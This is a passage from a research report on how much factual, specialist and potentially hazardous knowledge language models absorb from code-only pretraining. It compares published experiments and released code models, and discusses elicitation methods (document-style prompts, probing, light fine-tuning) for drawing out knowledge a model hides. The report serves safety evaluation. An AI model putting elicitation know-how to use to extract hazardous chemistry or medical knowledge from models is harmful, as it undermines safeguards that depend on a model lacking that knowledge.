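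Leakage through prose could well explain these results, since markup and discussions contain much more human language than program files do. But a third swap had a larger effect. Replacing 10% of the code with synthetic Python exercises whose solutions had been formally verified improved reasoning by 9%. Programming exercises are an unlikely source of knowledge about the world, so a better reasoning score does not mean that a model has learned more facts. The team reports reasoning and programming scores for these three swaps but no world-knowledge score, which would have shown how much more a model learns about the world from a loose code-only corpus than from a strict one.

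### Adding code without taking text away

In all six main mixtures, each added token of code replaces a token of text. A fall in knowledge could therefore be due entirely to the missing text. Petty and colleagues designed a second kind of mixture to address this problem.

They trained models with 374 million parameters on text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and on code from GitHub. They repeated every mixture with five different random starting points, which shows how much the scores vary by luck. Write *m* for the share of code in the data. In what they call the competitive design, the total stays at 132 billion tokens:

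code tokens = *m* × 132 billion

text tokens = (1 − *m*) × 132 billion

With 90% code, a model reads only 13.2 billion tokens of text. In the additive design, the text stays at 132 billion tokens and the code comes on top:

total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − *m*)

The total is 165 billion tokens with 20% code and 264 billion with 50%, the highest share of code in the additive mixtures. Every additive model is trained on the same amount of text, so a lower score cannot be due to less text. But models with more code also train for longer, so the researchers trained text-only models on the same total numbers of tokens for comparison.

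They tested the models on BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, excluding those about programming. Scores on the general knowledge task, which includes questions such as how many legs a horse has, fell as the share of code rose in both the additive and competitive designs. Scores also fell on tasks about implied meanings, shared word roots and reasoning about imaginary situations. Arithmetic improved with more code, although in the competitive design it peaked at 40% to 50% code and then tended to decline. A later journal version, by Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), keeps the conclusion that more code can harm performance on tasks involving factual knowledge.

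Code therefore seems to do some harm beyond displacing text. Petty and colleagues suggest that a model learns to handle language less well when language makes up a smaller share of its training data. Another possibility is that code takes up some of the limited capacity of a model with 374 million parameters.

These results call for caution because the researchers found the general-knowledge task by looking for tasks whose scores went down, and among so many tasks some would go down by chance. They checked for this by shuffling the code shares at random and recalculating the trends. On multiple-choice tasks in the competitive design, the average effect of code was no different from chance. But the effects were more spread out than chance would produce (p = 0.0002), and the most improved quarter of tasks improved by more than chance would produce (p = 0.006). So code does change what a model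 is good at, but the evidence that it harms general knowledge is weaker than it would be if the researchers had tested only that task.

Adding 132 billion tokens of code lowered the general-knowledge score, which is evidence against code being a rich source of everyday facts. But the additive design measures only the net effect of what a model gains and loses from code. A model trained on 132 billion tokens of web pages has already seen many mentions of horses, so code won't help it answer that question. The facts a model is most likely to learn from code are ones that web pages rarely mention, such as the settings in a piece of laboratory software. To detect that learning, researchers would need questions about facts that appear in the code but hardly anywhere in the text. The study also has no code-only model, because the competitive mixtures stop at 90% code.

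### Replacing web text with Python

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) studied what developers can do when they run out of text. One option they tested was replacing up to 90% of the web text with Python files. They trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, with five models from different random starting points at each mixing rate. The results seem at first to show that code can replace much of the text without loss.

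They then corrected the results on 19 language tasks for guessing and averaged them. The average did not fall until more than half of the data was Python, after which it fell quickly.

This does not mean that Python supplied the facts in the missing text, because the study's 19 tasks are a poor guide to how many facts a model knows. They include school science questions, story endings and summaries, but neither TriviaQA nor Natural Questions. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained some models on 21 billion tokens of web text four times over, instead of on 84 billion different tokens. The average scores were 22.8% and 22.1%, which is no real difference, even though the repeated data contained only a quarter as much distinct text.

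The study gives clearer evidence that code teaches models to keep track of a changing situation. In the bAbI test, a model answers questions about very short stories, often by tracking where people and objects are. Models trained only on C4, whose creators had removed anything resembling code, scored 0.0%, including the largest, which had 8.7 billion parameters and trained on 178 billion tokens. Scores jumped as soon as the researchers added Python. Models trained on OSCAR, a noisier collection of web pages, mostly scored around 15% to 20%, which the researchers attribute to OSCAR containing some code. Following a program constantly requires this kind of tracking, and a model can learn it from code without learning any particular fact.

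Experiments from 2024 filled two gaps in this study. Aryabumi and colleagues tested recall and trained a model without ordinary text, and Petty and colleagues separated the effect of adding code from the effect of removing text.

### Removing comments and names

Experiments that vary the share of code in pretraining treat all code as one category, so they cannot show whether a model learns from the comments, the strings, the identifiers or the program itself. Testing this requires removing one of these from the training files and training again.

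In *Which Programming Language and What Features at Pre-training Stage Affect Downstream Logical...* (2024), Uchiyama, Kojima and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each on a single programming language or a single collection of text. Each model read about 200 million tokens three times. The main test was a logic puzzle in which the model reads a list of invented statements and a hypothesis, then has to answer PROVED, DISPROVED or UNKNOWN. The prompt includes three worked examples.

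The researchers then changed the Python files in stages and trained a new model on each version:

| Training files | Accuracy on the logic puzzle |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Python | 0.34 |
| Comments and docstrings removed | 0.23 |
| Comments and docstrings removed, identifiers replaced by random characters | 0.00 |
| Comments and docstrings removed, identifiers shuffled within each file | 0.00 |

Guessing among the three possible answers scores about 0.33, and Uchiyama and colleagues acknowledge that their best results are close to chance. The scores do show whether a model gives one of the three permitted answers at all. Two models trained on web pages scored 0.00, and in the published examples one of them repeatedly copies phrases from the prompt. When the researchers trained larger models further on 10,000 logic problems, the order reversed, with the web-page model scoring 0.50 and the Python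 model 0.34.

So the fall from 0.34 to 0.00 is a loss of the ability to read an English prompt and reply in the right form. It suggests that comments and identifiers are one way a code model learns language. The words also have to be used sensibly, because the model in the last row, trained on real English names in the wrong places, failed just as badly. These results don't measure factual knowledge. The researchers chose the puzzle because it requires no knowledge of the world, and the prompt supplies every statement the model needs.

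They also left the string literals unchanged, so words such as `'remove'` and `'continue'` remain in their published sample after every change. In the hospital script from the start of this report, the first change would delete the comment about latex allergy and the docstring about interpreters. The second would turn `FASTING_HOURS` into something like `qT7xLm2a`, leaving the 2 and the 6 unexplained. The table of anticoagulants and their antidotes would stay intact, and so would the message about stopping warfarin five days before surgery. A model could therefore fail the logic puzzle completely and still have had the chance to memorise the antidote to heparin.

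A second experiment removed comments from code and tested models on science questions, which sounds closer to a test of knowledge. In *Eliciting Better Multilingual Structured Reasoning from LLMs through Code*, Li, Alkhouli and colleagues (2024) gave BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with about 7 billion parameters, light extra training on code. One version of the code had its original English comments, another had comments translated into several languages, and a third had none. The model trained on translated comments generally did best on the science questions, and the model trained without comments did worst.

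BLOOMZ had already been trained on a great deal of text, so this experiment doesn't show what a model learns from code alone. The extra training also seems to have changed the form of the answers more than the knowledge behind them. With translated comments, accuracy in English rose from 61.5% to 76.2%, while the share of unusable answers fell from about 19% to 9%. When the models produced usable answers, their reasoning was nearly identical. The researchers also chose tasks whose question and context contain the knowledge needed to answer.

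More recent work on comments is mostly about programming. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) compares models trained with and without comments. Those trained with comments fixed two to three times as many bugs when the faulty code also had comments, but the training made little difference when it had none. Comments help a model understand the code beside them, but a bug-fixing score doesn't measure whether the model also remembers a medical rule stated in a comment.

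Two studies from 2025 bear on the question indirectly. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) includes an experiment that kept only Python files with comments in English or Japanese. This changes which comments a model sees but does not remove them, so it cannot show what comments contribute. *ObscuraCoder* describes training on obfuscated code, in which the usual names are disguised, to help code models rely less on a program's surface form and learn from less data. Asking factual questions of a model trained entirely on such files could help researchers study leakage.

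No published experiment appears to have removed comments, strings or documentation from a code corpus and then measured factual recall. Such an experiment would not need an especially large amount of compute. Aryabumi and colleagues used 4,736 hours of processor time on Google's TPUs to train one of their small models on 200 billion tokens. A team could train four such models in under 19,000 hours, one each on intact files, files without comments, files with blank strings and files with random names. The test questions would need to include facts that the team had already found in the files. Otherwise the team could not tell whether a model with a low score had failed to learn the facts or had never seen them.

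### Small models and missing tests

The largest model in the mixing experiments by Aryabumi, Petty and Muennighoff has 8.7 billion parameters and was trained only on text. The only code-only models with a published score for open recall are the small ones that Aryabumi and colleagues trained. Recall depends heavily on size. When they increased some of their models from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with the same amount of training, world knowledge scores nearly tripled. Those models were trained on mixtures of code and text or switched from code to text. Aryabumi and colleagues report no score for code alone at the larger size. If that score also tripled, it would be between 4% and 5%, which would be harder to attribute to chance.

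Aryabumi and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger models and longer training. That is reasonable for the ranking, since a large text model will presumably always know more than a large code model. It is less reliable for the absolute amount of leakage, which is what matters for safety. A bigger model can remember facts that appear only a few times, and current code models train for far longer. JetBrains trained Mellum on 4 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as these experimental models. StarCoder, which is also much larger than they are, scores above chance on MMLU. This does not contradict the 86% fall, because StarCoder's training data included a great deal of prose and MMLU is multiple choice.

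The questions may also miss the kind of knowledge that code contains. Quiz questions and Google searches lean towards people, places and popular culture, so a code-only model might know the genetic code from bioinformatics software and still score close to zero on them. The 86% fall is good evidence that code is a poor source of quiz answers, but weaker evidence about chemistry or medicine.

None of these teams tested for hazardous knowledge, and Aryabumi and colleagues state that they did not study the effect of code on safety or bias. They would probably have learned little from running WMDP on their models. At 470 million parameters, even a text model is likely to score close to chance, so a code model with the same score could not be called safer. A useful comparison would need models large enough that the text-trained one scores well above chance on the biology and chemistry questions.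 No team appears to have trained a code-only model of that size alongside a matching text model and tested both.

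## How much general knowledge released code models show

Companies and research groups have released code models far larger than the 470-million-parameter ones that Aryabumi and colleagues trained, and several developers have tested theirs on general knowledge. The results help show whether the poor recall of a small code-only model also occurs at the sizes people use. They are harder to interpret than results from a controlled experiment because the models weren't built for comparison and usually differ in size, data, length of training and starting point all at once.

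### StarCoderBase and general models of its time

StarCoderBase, the base version of StarCoder, is the best-documented large code model trained from random parameters. It has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on one trillion tokens, about a fifth of them natural language. Its developers, Li and colleagues, tested it on MMLU and on CoQA, in which a model reads a passage and answers a series of linked questions about it. The CoQA score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words in the model's answers overlap with those in the reference answers.

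They compared it with CodeGen-Multi, an earlier code model from Salesforce, and with three general models: GPT-NeoX, from the research group EleutherAI, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA. The fourth column includes the correction for guessing.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | MMLU (%) | MMLU, corrected (%) | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi | 16 | 27.8 | 4 | 0.59 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 | 32.9 | 11 | 0.73 |
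| StarCoderBase | 15.5 | 34.2 | 12 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 | 35.1 | 13 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 | 46.9 | 29 | 0.73 |

The code model StarCoderBase scores less than a point below LLaMA-7B, a general model, on MMLU. The two remain close after correcting for guessing, but both had little of the knowledge tested. A model that could answer about one question in eight and guessed the rest would match StarCoderBase's score.

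LLaMA-7B is also the wrong model to compare with StarCoderBase, because it has less than half as many parameters. LLaMA-13B is much closer in size, and Meta trained it on about a trillion tokens too. Its raw score is about a third higher than StarCoderBase's. By corrected score, StarCoderBase shows roughly two-fifths as much knowledge on this test as LLaMA-13B.

StarCoderBase beat the larger GPT-NeoX, but EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX on fewer than half as many tokens, so the result does not show that models learn as much from code as from text.

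The gap between StarCoderBase and LLaMA-13B is much narrower on CoQA, where they scored 0.67 and 0.73. CoQA questions come with a passage that contains the answers, so the test measures reading more than memory. GPT-NeoX matched LLaMA-13B on CoQA despite scoring 14 points lower on MMLU. These results fit the controlled experiments, where training on code alone damaged recall more than reasoning.

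Li and colleagues then trained StarCoderBase on another 35 billion tokens of Python to make StarCoder. The MMLU score fell slightly to 33.9%, which could easily be due to chance, and the CoQA score stayed the same. The small amount of extra code had no clear effect on general knowledge.

### Code models that began as text models

Salesforce trained CodeGen-Multi first on the Pile, a large public collection that mixes general text with code, and then on code in several programming languages. OpenAI similarly made Codex, the model behind the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, by training GPT models further on public code from GitHub (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*).

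In *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022), Madaan and colleagues found that Codex, when given tasks written as Python, did better than text models, including GPT-3, at tasks such as putting the steps of an everyday plan in order. This is good evidence that a code format helps a model lay out a structured answer. But Codex had already trained on books and web pages, so it could have learned common sense, such as that people fill a kettle before they boil it, from those rather than from code.

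Meta's *Code Llama* (2023) shows why developers like to start with a text model. Meta took Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens, only 80 billion of them code, and trained it on 500 billion more, 85% of them code. It also trained a model identical to the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama from scratch on the same mix. By the end, that model predicted its data only as well as Code Llama had about halfway through, so starting from text saved about half of the training. Comparing the two models on MMLU would measure how much of Code Llama's knowledge came from Llama 2, since they differ only in their starting point.

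The nearest published comparison comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-Coder*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter code model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. For version 1.5, they instead trained DeepSeek's general model of about the same size on 2 trillion tokens of mostly code. The new version scored 49.1% on MMLU, up from 36.6%, which doubles the score corrected for guessing from 15% to 32%. The two versions were practically level on MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, at 60.4% and 60.6%, so similar skill in basic Python doesn't imply similar general knowledge.

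The starting point may not explain all of that difference, because Guo and colleagues also changed the data. They cut source code from 87% of the mix to 70% and added more text about mathematics and programming. They concluded that the best code models are built on strong general models, because programmers give instructions in ordinary language.

Most other developers have taken the same view. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2024) built the code models in *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* from Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 models. They score 68.0% on MMLU with 7 billion parameters and 79.1% with 32 billion. The smaller model in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) scores 60.5% in the same comparison. DeepSeek built it from a general model already trained on 4.2 trillion tokens. All three scores therefore come from general models that were given further training in programming.

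A code model built from a general language model can still score low, because long training on code can make it lose general knowledge. Alibaba made CodeQwen1.5 by training a general model on about 3 trillion tokens of code-related data, and it scores only 40.5%.

Forgetting also complicates an experiment by Hui and colleagues, who tried three data mixes for their 7-billion-parameter model. MMLU was 42.8% with code alone, 56.8% with 85% code, and 62.9% with 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics. The 42.8% may not show how much a model can learn from code, because the paper does not state which parameters the test runs started from and describes the whole series as a continuation of Qwen2.5. If the test runs also began from Qwen2.5, 42.8% is what was left of the general model's knowledge after a long stretch of pure code.

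### Models that started with code

The best evidence would come from models trained only on program files. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) lists CodeParrot as a model trained only on code from GitHub, and PolyCoder, from the same year, was trained almost entirely on code. The study measured how well models write programs and how well they predict code in twelve languages, but it did not test their knowledge of subjects such as history or medicine. PolyCoder has only 2.7 billion parameters, so an MMLU score might have been too close to chance to be useful.

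The larger models that started from random parameters were all trained on some prose as well as code. The StarCoderBase score below comes from Li and colleagues, and the others from the comparison by Hui and colleagues. Scores from different teams seem comparable, since Hui and colleagues report 36.4% for the mid-sized DeepSeek-Coder model and Guo and colleagues report 36.6%.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Text in the training data | MMLU (%) | Corrected (%) |
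|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 | 2 | 13%: Markdown, StackExchange, Chinese articles | 25.8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 | 2 | Same | 36.4 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33 | 2 | Same | 39.4 | 19 |
| StarCoderBase | 15.5 | 1 | About 20%: Markdown, GitHub issues, HTML, notebooks | 34.2 | 12 |
| StarCoder 2 | 3 | 3.3 | Markdown, issues, pull requests, Stack Overflow, documentation | 36.6 | 15 |
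| StarCoder 2 | 15 | 4.3 | Perhaps 25%: as above, plus HTML, Wikipedia, research papers, mathematical web pages | 48.8 | 32 |

The last score comes from MMLU-Redux, a subset of MMLU questions that researchers checked for errors. Hui and colleagues list 64.1% for this model on MMLU itself, probably by a copying mistake. They give the same figure for the model on a different test, HellaSwag, and only 49.2% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. For every other model in their comparison, the MMLU and MMLU-Redux scores are within three points of each other.

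Text makes up 13% of DeepSeek-Coder's training data, or about 260 billion of its 2 trillion tokens. Of these, 200 billion are English text from Markdown files and StackExchange. The other 60 billion, 3% of the data, are Chinese articles unrelated to code, which Guo and colleagues added to improve the model's Chinese. They amount to about ten times the size of English Wikipedia, and a model can sometimes answer a question in English with a fact it learned in Chinese. Even the part labelled source code is about 9% HTML, notebooks, R Markdown and TeX, a language for typesetting scientific papers.

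Lozhkov and colleagues trained the smallest StarCoder 2 model without Wikipedia, the research papers or the mathematical web pages, so its corrected score of 15% must have come from code and the text around it. The largest model, which was trained on those sources, scores slightly higher than LLaMA-13B, a general model of similar size, though after about four times as much training.

Mishra, Stallone and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Code Models*, trained IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite model from scratch on 4 trillion tokens of code, then on 500 billion more tokens, a fifth of them text from sources such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl. Testing the model on MMLU after each phase would show how much general knowledge it had learned from code and how much the 100 billion tokens of text added, but their published tests cover programming, mathematics and the use of software tools.

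*Seed-Coder* (2025) describes another 8-billion-parameter model, which the Chinese company ByteDance trained from scratch on 6 trillion tokens. The developers excluded general web data and acknowledge that the model's general language understanding is limited. However, they used about 1.2 trillion tokens of "code-related" web pages, not all of which were about code. Their first filter found 99% of the relevant pages in a test sample, but more than half of the pages it selected were irrelevant. A language model then graded the pages for quality and scored online shops so highly that the developers had to adjust the thresholds for each type of site. A model trained on such pages could learn a fair amount about consumer goods.

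Newer releases, including Mellum and the 2026 coding models, have not produced a cleaner case.

### Which subjects the points come from

Developers seldom publish MMLU scores subject by subject, so it is hard to tell whether a code model earns its points in computing and mathematics or in medicine, law and history. Hui and colleagues give a partial breakdown, with a separate score for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. This group includes computing, physics, chemistry and biology, but not clinical medicine. It makes up a little over a fifth of the questions, so the score on everything else is roughly

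other subjects = (MMLU score − 0.21 × science score) / 0.79

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Science and mathematics (%) | Other subjects (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 2 | 3 | 34.9 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 6.7 | 34.2 | 37 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7 | 39.8 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 33 | 39.5 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (text-initialised) | 0.5 | 34.4 | 44 |

The four models that started from random parameters do about as well outside science as in it, so their points do not all come from computing and mathematics. Their corrected scores on the other subjects are between 16% and 19%. Reading skill probably accounts for part of these scores, since many of the law and history questions include a passage that supplies some of the facts.

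A code model's knowledge leans more towards technical subjects than that of a model trained first on text. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model, which began with text, has a fourteenth of the parameters of the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder 2 model. It scores about five points lower than the StarCoder 2 model in science and mathematics but about five points higher in everything else.

None of these results measures medical knowledge separately. MMLU groups the clinical subjects with others such as accounting, marketing and nutrition, so a code model could score 37% outside science with some knowledge of business and none of medicine.

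On legal tasks, Li and colleagues report that StarCoderBase scored 19.0% on five-option reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and 53.2% on choosing which of two court cases better supported an argument. Both scores are close to what guessing would earn. But OPT, a general model from Meta with 175 billion parameters, scored 22.0% and 53.2% on the same tasks, so StarCoderBase's low scores are weak evidence about the effect of training on code.

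Code models seem to pick up everyday knowledge more easily than school subjects. In HellaSwag, a model is given a description of an ordinary activity and must choose the most sensible of four continuations. The 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder scored 53.8%, or 38% after correction for guessing, compared with a corrected 15% on MMLU. The smallest version scored at chance on MMLU but a corrected 19% on HellaSwag. Some of this may be fluency, because a model can reject a continuation that reads badly without understanding the activity. Version 1.5, whose training started from a text model, scored a corrected 60% on HellaSwag.

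### Why the small experiments found a larger loss

Aryabumi and colleagues found that training on code alone cut world knowledge by 86%, while StarCoderBase scored almost as well as LLaMA-7B. These results conflict much less if we compare StarCoderBase with LLaMA-13B, the text model that best matches it. StarCoderBase's corrected MMLU score is 58% lower than LLaMA-13B's, which leaves the difference between a 58% loss and an 86% loss unexplained.

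Model size affects how much a code model knows. The three DeepSeek-Coder models trained on the same mix for the same number of tokens, so size is the main difference between them. Their corrected scores, from smallest to largest, were 1%, 15% and 19%. The experimental code-only model was about a third the size of the smallest, so it would almost certainly have scored at chance on MMLU.

But size does not explain why StarCoderBase's loss relative to a matching text model should be smaller. Text models also learn more as they grow, and they may gain more than code models do. LLaMA's corrected score rose 16 points between 7 and 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-Coder's rose only 4 between 6.7 and 33 billion. One possible explanation is that the middle DeepSeek-Coder model had already learned most of the general knowledge in its data, leaving little for a larger model to add. If so, the corpus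 limits leakage, and a bigger model cannot raise that limit very far. Three models from one company are not enough to establish this.

The evidence on training length is weaker. StarCoderBase trained on five times as many tokens as the experimental model. The smallest StarCoder 2 model has a fifth of StarCoderBase's parameters but trained on more than three times as many tokens, and it scored slightly higher, which suggests that longer training helps. But Lozhkov and colleagues also added Stack Overflow and a much larger collection of code to the training data, either of which could have raised the score.

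The experimental "100% code" model and StarCoderBase differ less in their share of text than their labels suggest. A fifth of the experimental model's data was markup, and about a fifth of StarCoderBase's was natural language. That is roughly 40 billion tokens of markup and at least 200 billion of natural language. StarCoderBase also trained on GitHub issues, where people explain things in full sentences. There is good evidence that adding ordinary text preserves a lot of knowledge. In the controlled experiment, the loss was only 31% when a quarter of the data was text, and in the test runs by Hui and colleagues, reducing code from 100% to 85% of the mix raised the MMLU score by 14 points. But StarCoderBase's text is mainly about software, so it probably taught the model less about the world than the same amount of web text would have.

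The remaining difference is that a model chooses from given answers on MMLU but has to produce its own on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. A model that has seen "warfarin" and "vitamin K" together in a drug table might pick vitamin K from four options but fail to name it unprompted. In the controlled experiments, the code-only model lost far less on the mostly multiple-choice reasoning tests than on recall, even after allowing for guessing. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the reasoning and recall tests also measured different abilities.

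Nobody appears to have published an open-recall score for a large code model trained from scratch. The test would be easy to run because StarCoderBase's parameters are public and Meta has published LLaMA-13B's results on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If StarCoderBase's recall were about 86% lower than LLaMA-13B's, the format of the test could account for the whole discrepancy. If it were only about 58% lower, StarCoderBase's longer training and larger supply of text would be the better explanation.

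## Attempts to draw harmful and specialist knowledge out of code models

How much a model seems to know depends partly on how researchers ask. Li and colleagues tested StarCoderBase on school math word problems. It solved 8.4% of them when it had to reason in English and 21.5% when it could write Python programs to work out the answers. When the researchers sampled 40 attempts at each program and chose the answer by vote, it solved 31.2%. Part of the gain came from Python doing the arithmetic correctly, but the model still had to understand a problem before it could write the program, so the 8.4% alone would have understated its ability.

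Elicitation is any method of drawing out a model's knowledge. A correct answer that would be hard to guess is good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the model may have learned the fact and failed to produce it in the form the question required. This is a problem for using code-only training as a safeguard, because the safeguard depends on showing that a model lacks certain knowledge.

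### Ways to ask

Plain English questions are a poor way to draw knowledge out of a base code model, because very few program files contain a question about medicine followed by the answer. If asked for the antidote to heparin, the model may well respond with another question or the start of a function.

Worked examples in the prompt help by showing the model what kind of document to continue. Li and colleagues opened their prompts with sample conversations between people and a helpful assistant, starting from a set that the AI company Anthropic had written. StarCoder then answered questions and followed instructions, which surprised the researchers because nobody had trained it to. They describe the assistant as "somewhat capable yet brittle". It sometimes gave wrong facts and could make offensive comments.

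Researchers can also imitate a kind of document that is common in the model's training data. Li and colleagues got technical answers by formatting the prompt as a GitHub issue, in which one user reports a problem and the model writes the next user's reply. To test for medical knowledge, they could have written the first rows of a drug table like the one in the hospital script and let the model fill in the next antidote. Researchers use the same idea when they ask for a comment that explains a formula, or for a program that needs the formula to work.

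Small changes to a prompt can substantially change a model's score. StarCoder's score on the HumanEval programming problems rose from 33.6% to 40.8% when Li and colleagues added a file name and a comment introducing the code as a correct solution. The same lines made almost no difference to StarCoderBase, and the comment without the file name lowered the score of a CodeGen model. So when researchers compare two models with a single prompt, part of the gap may exist only because the prompt suits one model better.

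Probing can test for knowledge without requiring the model to answer a question. A researcher records the model's internal activity while it processes true and false statements, then trains a small classifier on the recordings to distinguish the two. If the classifier also works on statements about new facts, the model probably contains the information in some form, even if it never outputs it. The method can mislead because the classifier may pick up on differences in wording or learn some of the facts itself. None of the studies below used probing.

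Light further training is the most powerful method, but its results are the hardest to interpret. In their paper on Codex, Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if researchers can get it to do the task by careful prompting, by training on far less data than pretraining used, or by altering its parameters directly, provided the method draws out an ability the model already has. This is difficult to check for factual knowledge, since a few thousand examples about chemistry could teach the model some chemistry. A more reliable design would train the model to answer multiple-choice questions about geography and then test it on chemistry.

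Chen and colleagues also show that a poor prompt can hide a model's ability. When they put sample programs with subtle bugs before each problem, Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct samples. The gap grew with model size, so a test using only the buggy samples would have underestimated the largest models most.

### Stereotypes

Social knowledge is the only kind of potentially harmful knowledge with published scores for a large code model trained from scratch. Li and colleagues tested StarCoderBase on StereoSet, a collection of sentences with a blank and three ways to fill it. In one example, which begins "our housekeeper is", the stereotypical completion is "Mexican", the anti-stereotypical one is "Italian", and the unrelated one is "computer".

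The stereotype score is the percentage of sentences for which a model finds the stereotypical completion more probable than the anti-stereotypical one. A model with no preference would score 50. A separate language score gives the percentage for which it prefers a meaningful completion to the unrelated one, which shows whether it understands the sentences at all. StereoSet combines the two:

combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

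A model that always chose a sensible completion and had no stereotypes would score 100.

| StereoSet | StarCoderBase | CodeGen-Multi, 16B (text-initialised) | LLaMA-13B (general model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score, gender | 58.8 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| Stereotype score, profession | 53.2 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Stereotype score, race | 56.5 | 60.6 | 64.9 |
| Stereotype score, religion | 55.7 | 56.2 | 58.0 |
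| Stereotype score, overall | 55.5 | 61.3 | 63.4 |
| Language score, overall | 86.2 | 87.3 | 87.6 |
| Combined score, overall | 76.7 | 67.6 | 64.1 |

StarCoderBase came closest to neutral in all four areas. Its language score is almost as high as LLaMA-13B's, so its answers were not random. Its overall stereotype score is 5.5 points from 50, about two-fifths of LLaMA-13B's distance of 13.4 points. Its corrected MMLU score is also roughly two-fifths of LLaMA-13B's. The match may be a coincidence, but a model trained on less text about people would plausibly learn fewer facts about them and fewer prejudices.

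StarCoder did worse on CrowS-Pairs, a different test of stereotypes on which 50 is again neutral. It scored 61.9 overall, against 67.8 for LLaMA-13B and 59.1 for CodeGen-Multi. It was almost neutral on gender, at 50.8, but scored 81.7 on disability, the same as LLaMA-13B, and 74.3 on religion, about two points below LLaMA-13B. The religion score is hard to reconcile with the 55.7 on StereoSet. A score near 50 on one set of sentences doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned the stereotypes, and StarCoder's training data evidently contained enough to teach it some.

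### Abusive text

RealToxicityPrompts measures how often a model produces abuse, using sentence openings that tend to prompt language models to produce toxic text. Li and colleagues had each model continue 10,000 of these openings for up to 128 tokens, then checked the results with an automatic classifier and a list of offensive words.

| Responses flagged (%) | By the classifier | By the word list |
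|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| CodeGen-Multi, 16B (text-initialised) | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-13B (general model) | 0.74 | 1.43 |

The classifier flagged about 42 of StarCoderBase's responses and 74 of LLaMA-13B's, a gap probably too large to be chance. But it flagged only about 21 of CodeGen-Multi's, even though that model was first trained on general text. If less exposure to abusive text were the main reason a model produces less of it, CodeGen-Multi should have had more flagged responses than StarCoderBase. CodeGen-Multi's later training on program files may have made it more likely to produce code or dry technical prose, while StarCoderBase also trained on GitHub discussions. In any case, the test measures what a model tends to write, which is a poor guide to what it has learned.

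Chen and colleagues came closer to separating what a model learned from text and what it learned from code. They studied Codex, a code model initialised from the text model GPT-3, and found that suitable prompts could make it write racist and otherwise harmful comments in programs. To see where the harmful output came from, they prompted both models to describe people of different genders, races and religions, and counted which words appeared near each group. The two models had broadly similar biases, though Codex's wording was less varied. Both used "terrorist" and "violent" more often near "Islam" than near other religions.

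The researchers then ran the same count on the comments in Codex's GitHub training data. Negative words, swear words and occupation names were no more common near words for these groups than elsewhere, so Codex probably inherited these associations from GPT-3's web text. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary code comments contain little open prejudice, but it covers only Python files, and counting neighbouring words is a crude measure.

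Codex's programs were also biased in how they classified people. Given the first line of a function called `gender`, the model usually assumed that there were only two genders. For a function called `race`, it often listed a few mutually exclusive categories, and several versions had just "white", "black" and "none". In a few cases, a prompt about sorting people by age led Codex to suggest sorting them by emotion as well. Chen and colleagues attribute these biases partly to programs that process data about people. GPT-3's web text may also have contributed, but a code-only model could learn these categories from the programs themselves, even if the comments were deleted.

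Codex's developers thought that it would do less harm than GPT-3 in typical use, because programmers tend to give it precise, neutral prompts, but that its worst outputs would be about as bad.

### Chemistry and biology

*Assessment of chemistry knowledge in large language models that generate code* (White, Hocky and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of specialist knowledge in code models. It set 84 problems as unfinished Python functions. Each included the names of the inputs and a comment describing the task, and the model had to write the rest. One problem required the Clausius–Clapeyron equation, which relates a liquid's vapour pressure to its temperature. For most problems, a program ran the finished function and checked the result. About two dozen, including all those that asked for a graph, had to be marked by a human expert.

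The table shows accuracy on the automatically marked problems. White and colleagues describe Meta's InCoder as trained only on code, though people use that label loosely. The other three models are text-initialised. OpenAI made code-davinci-002 for programming, then trained it further on human feedback to produce text-davinci-003.

| Topic | InCoder, 6B (%) | CodeGen, 16B (%) | code-davinci-002 (%) | text-davinci-003 (%) |
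|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chemistry | 29 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Biochemistry | 0 | 29 | 43 | 86 |
| Quantum mechanics | 20 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Thermodynamics | 10 | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Spectroscopy | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Chemical informatics | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Molecular dynamics | 0 | 13 | 63 | 88 |
| Simulation methods | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Statistics | 40 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| All topics | 17 | 35 | 72 | 75 |

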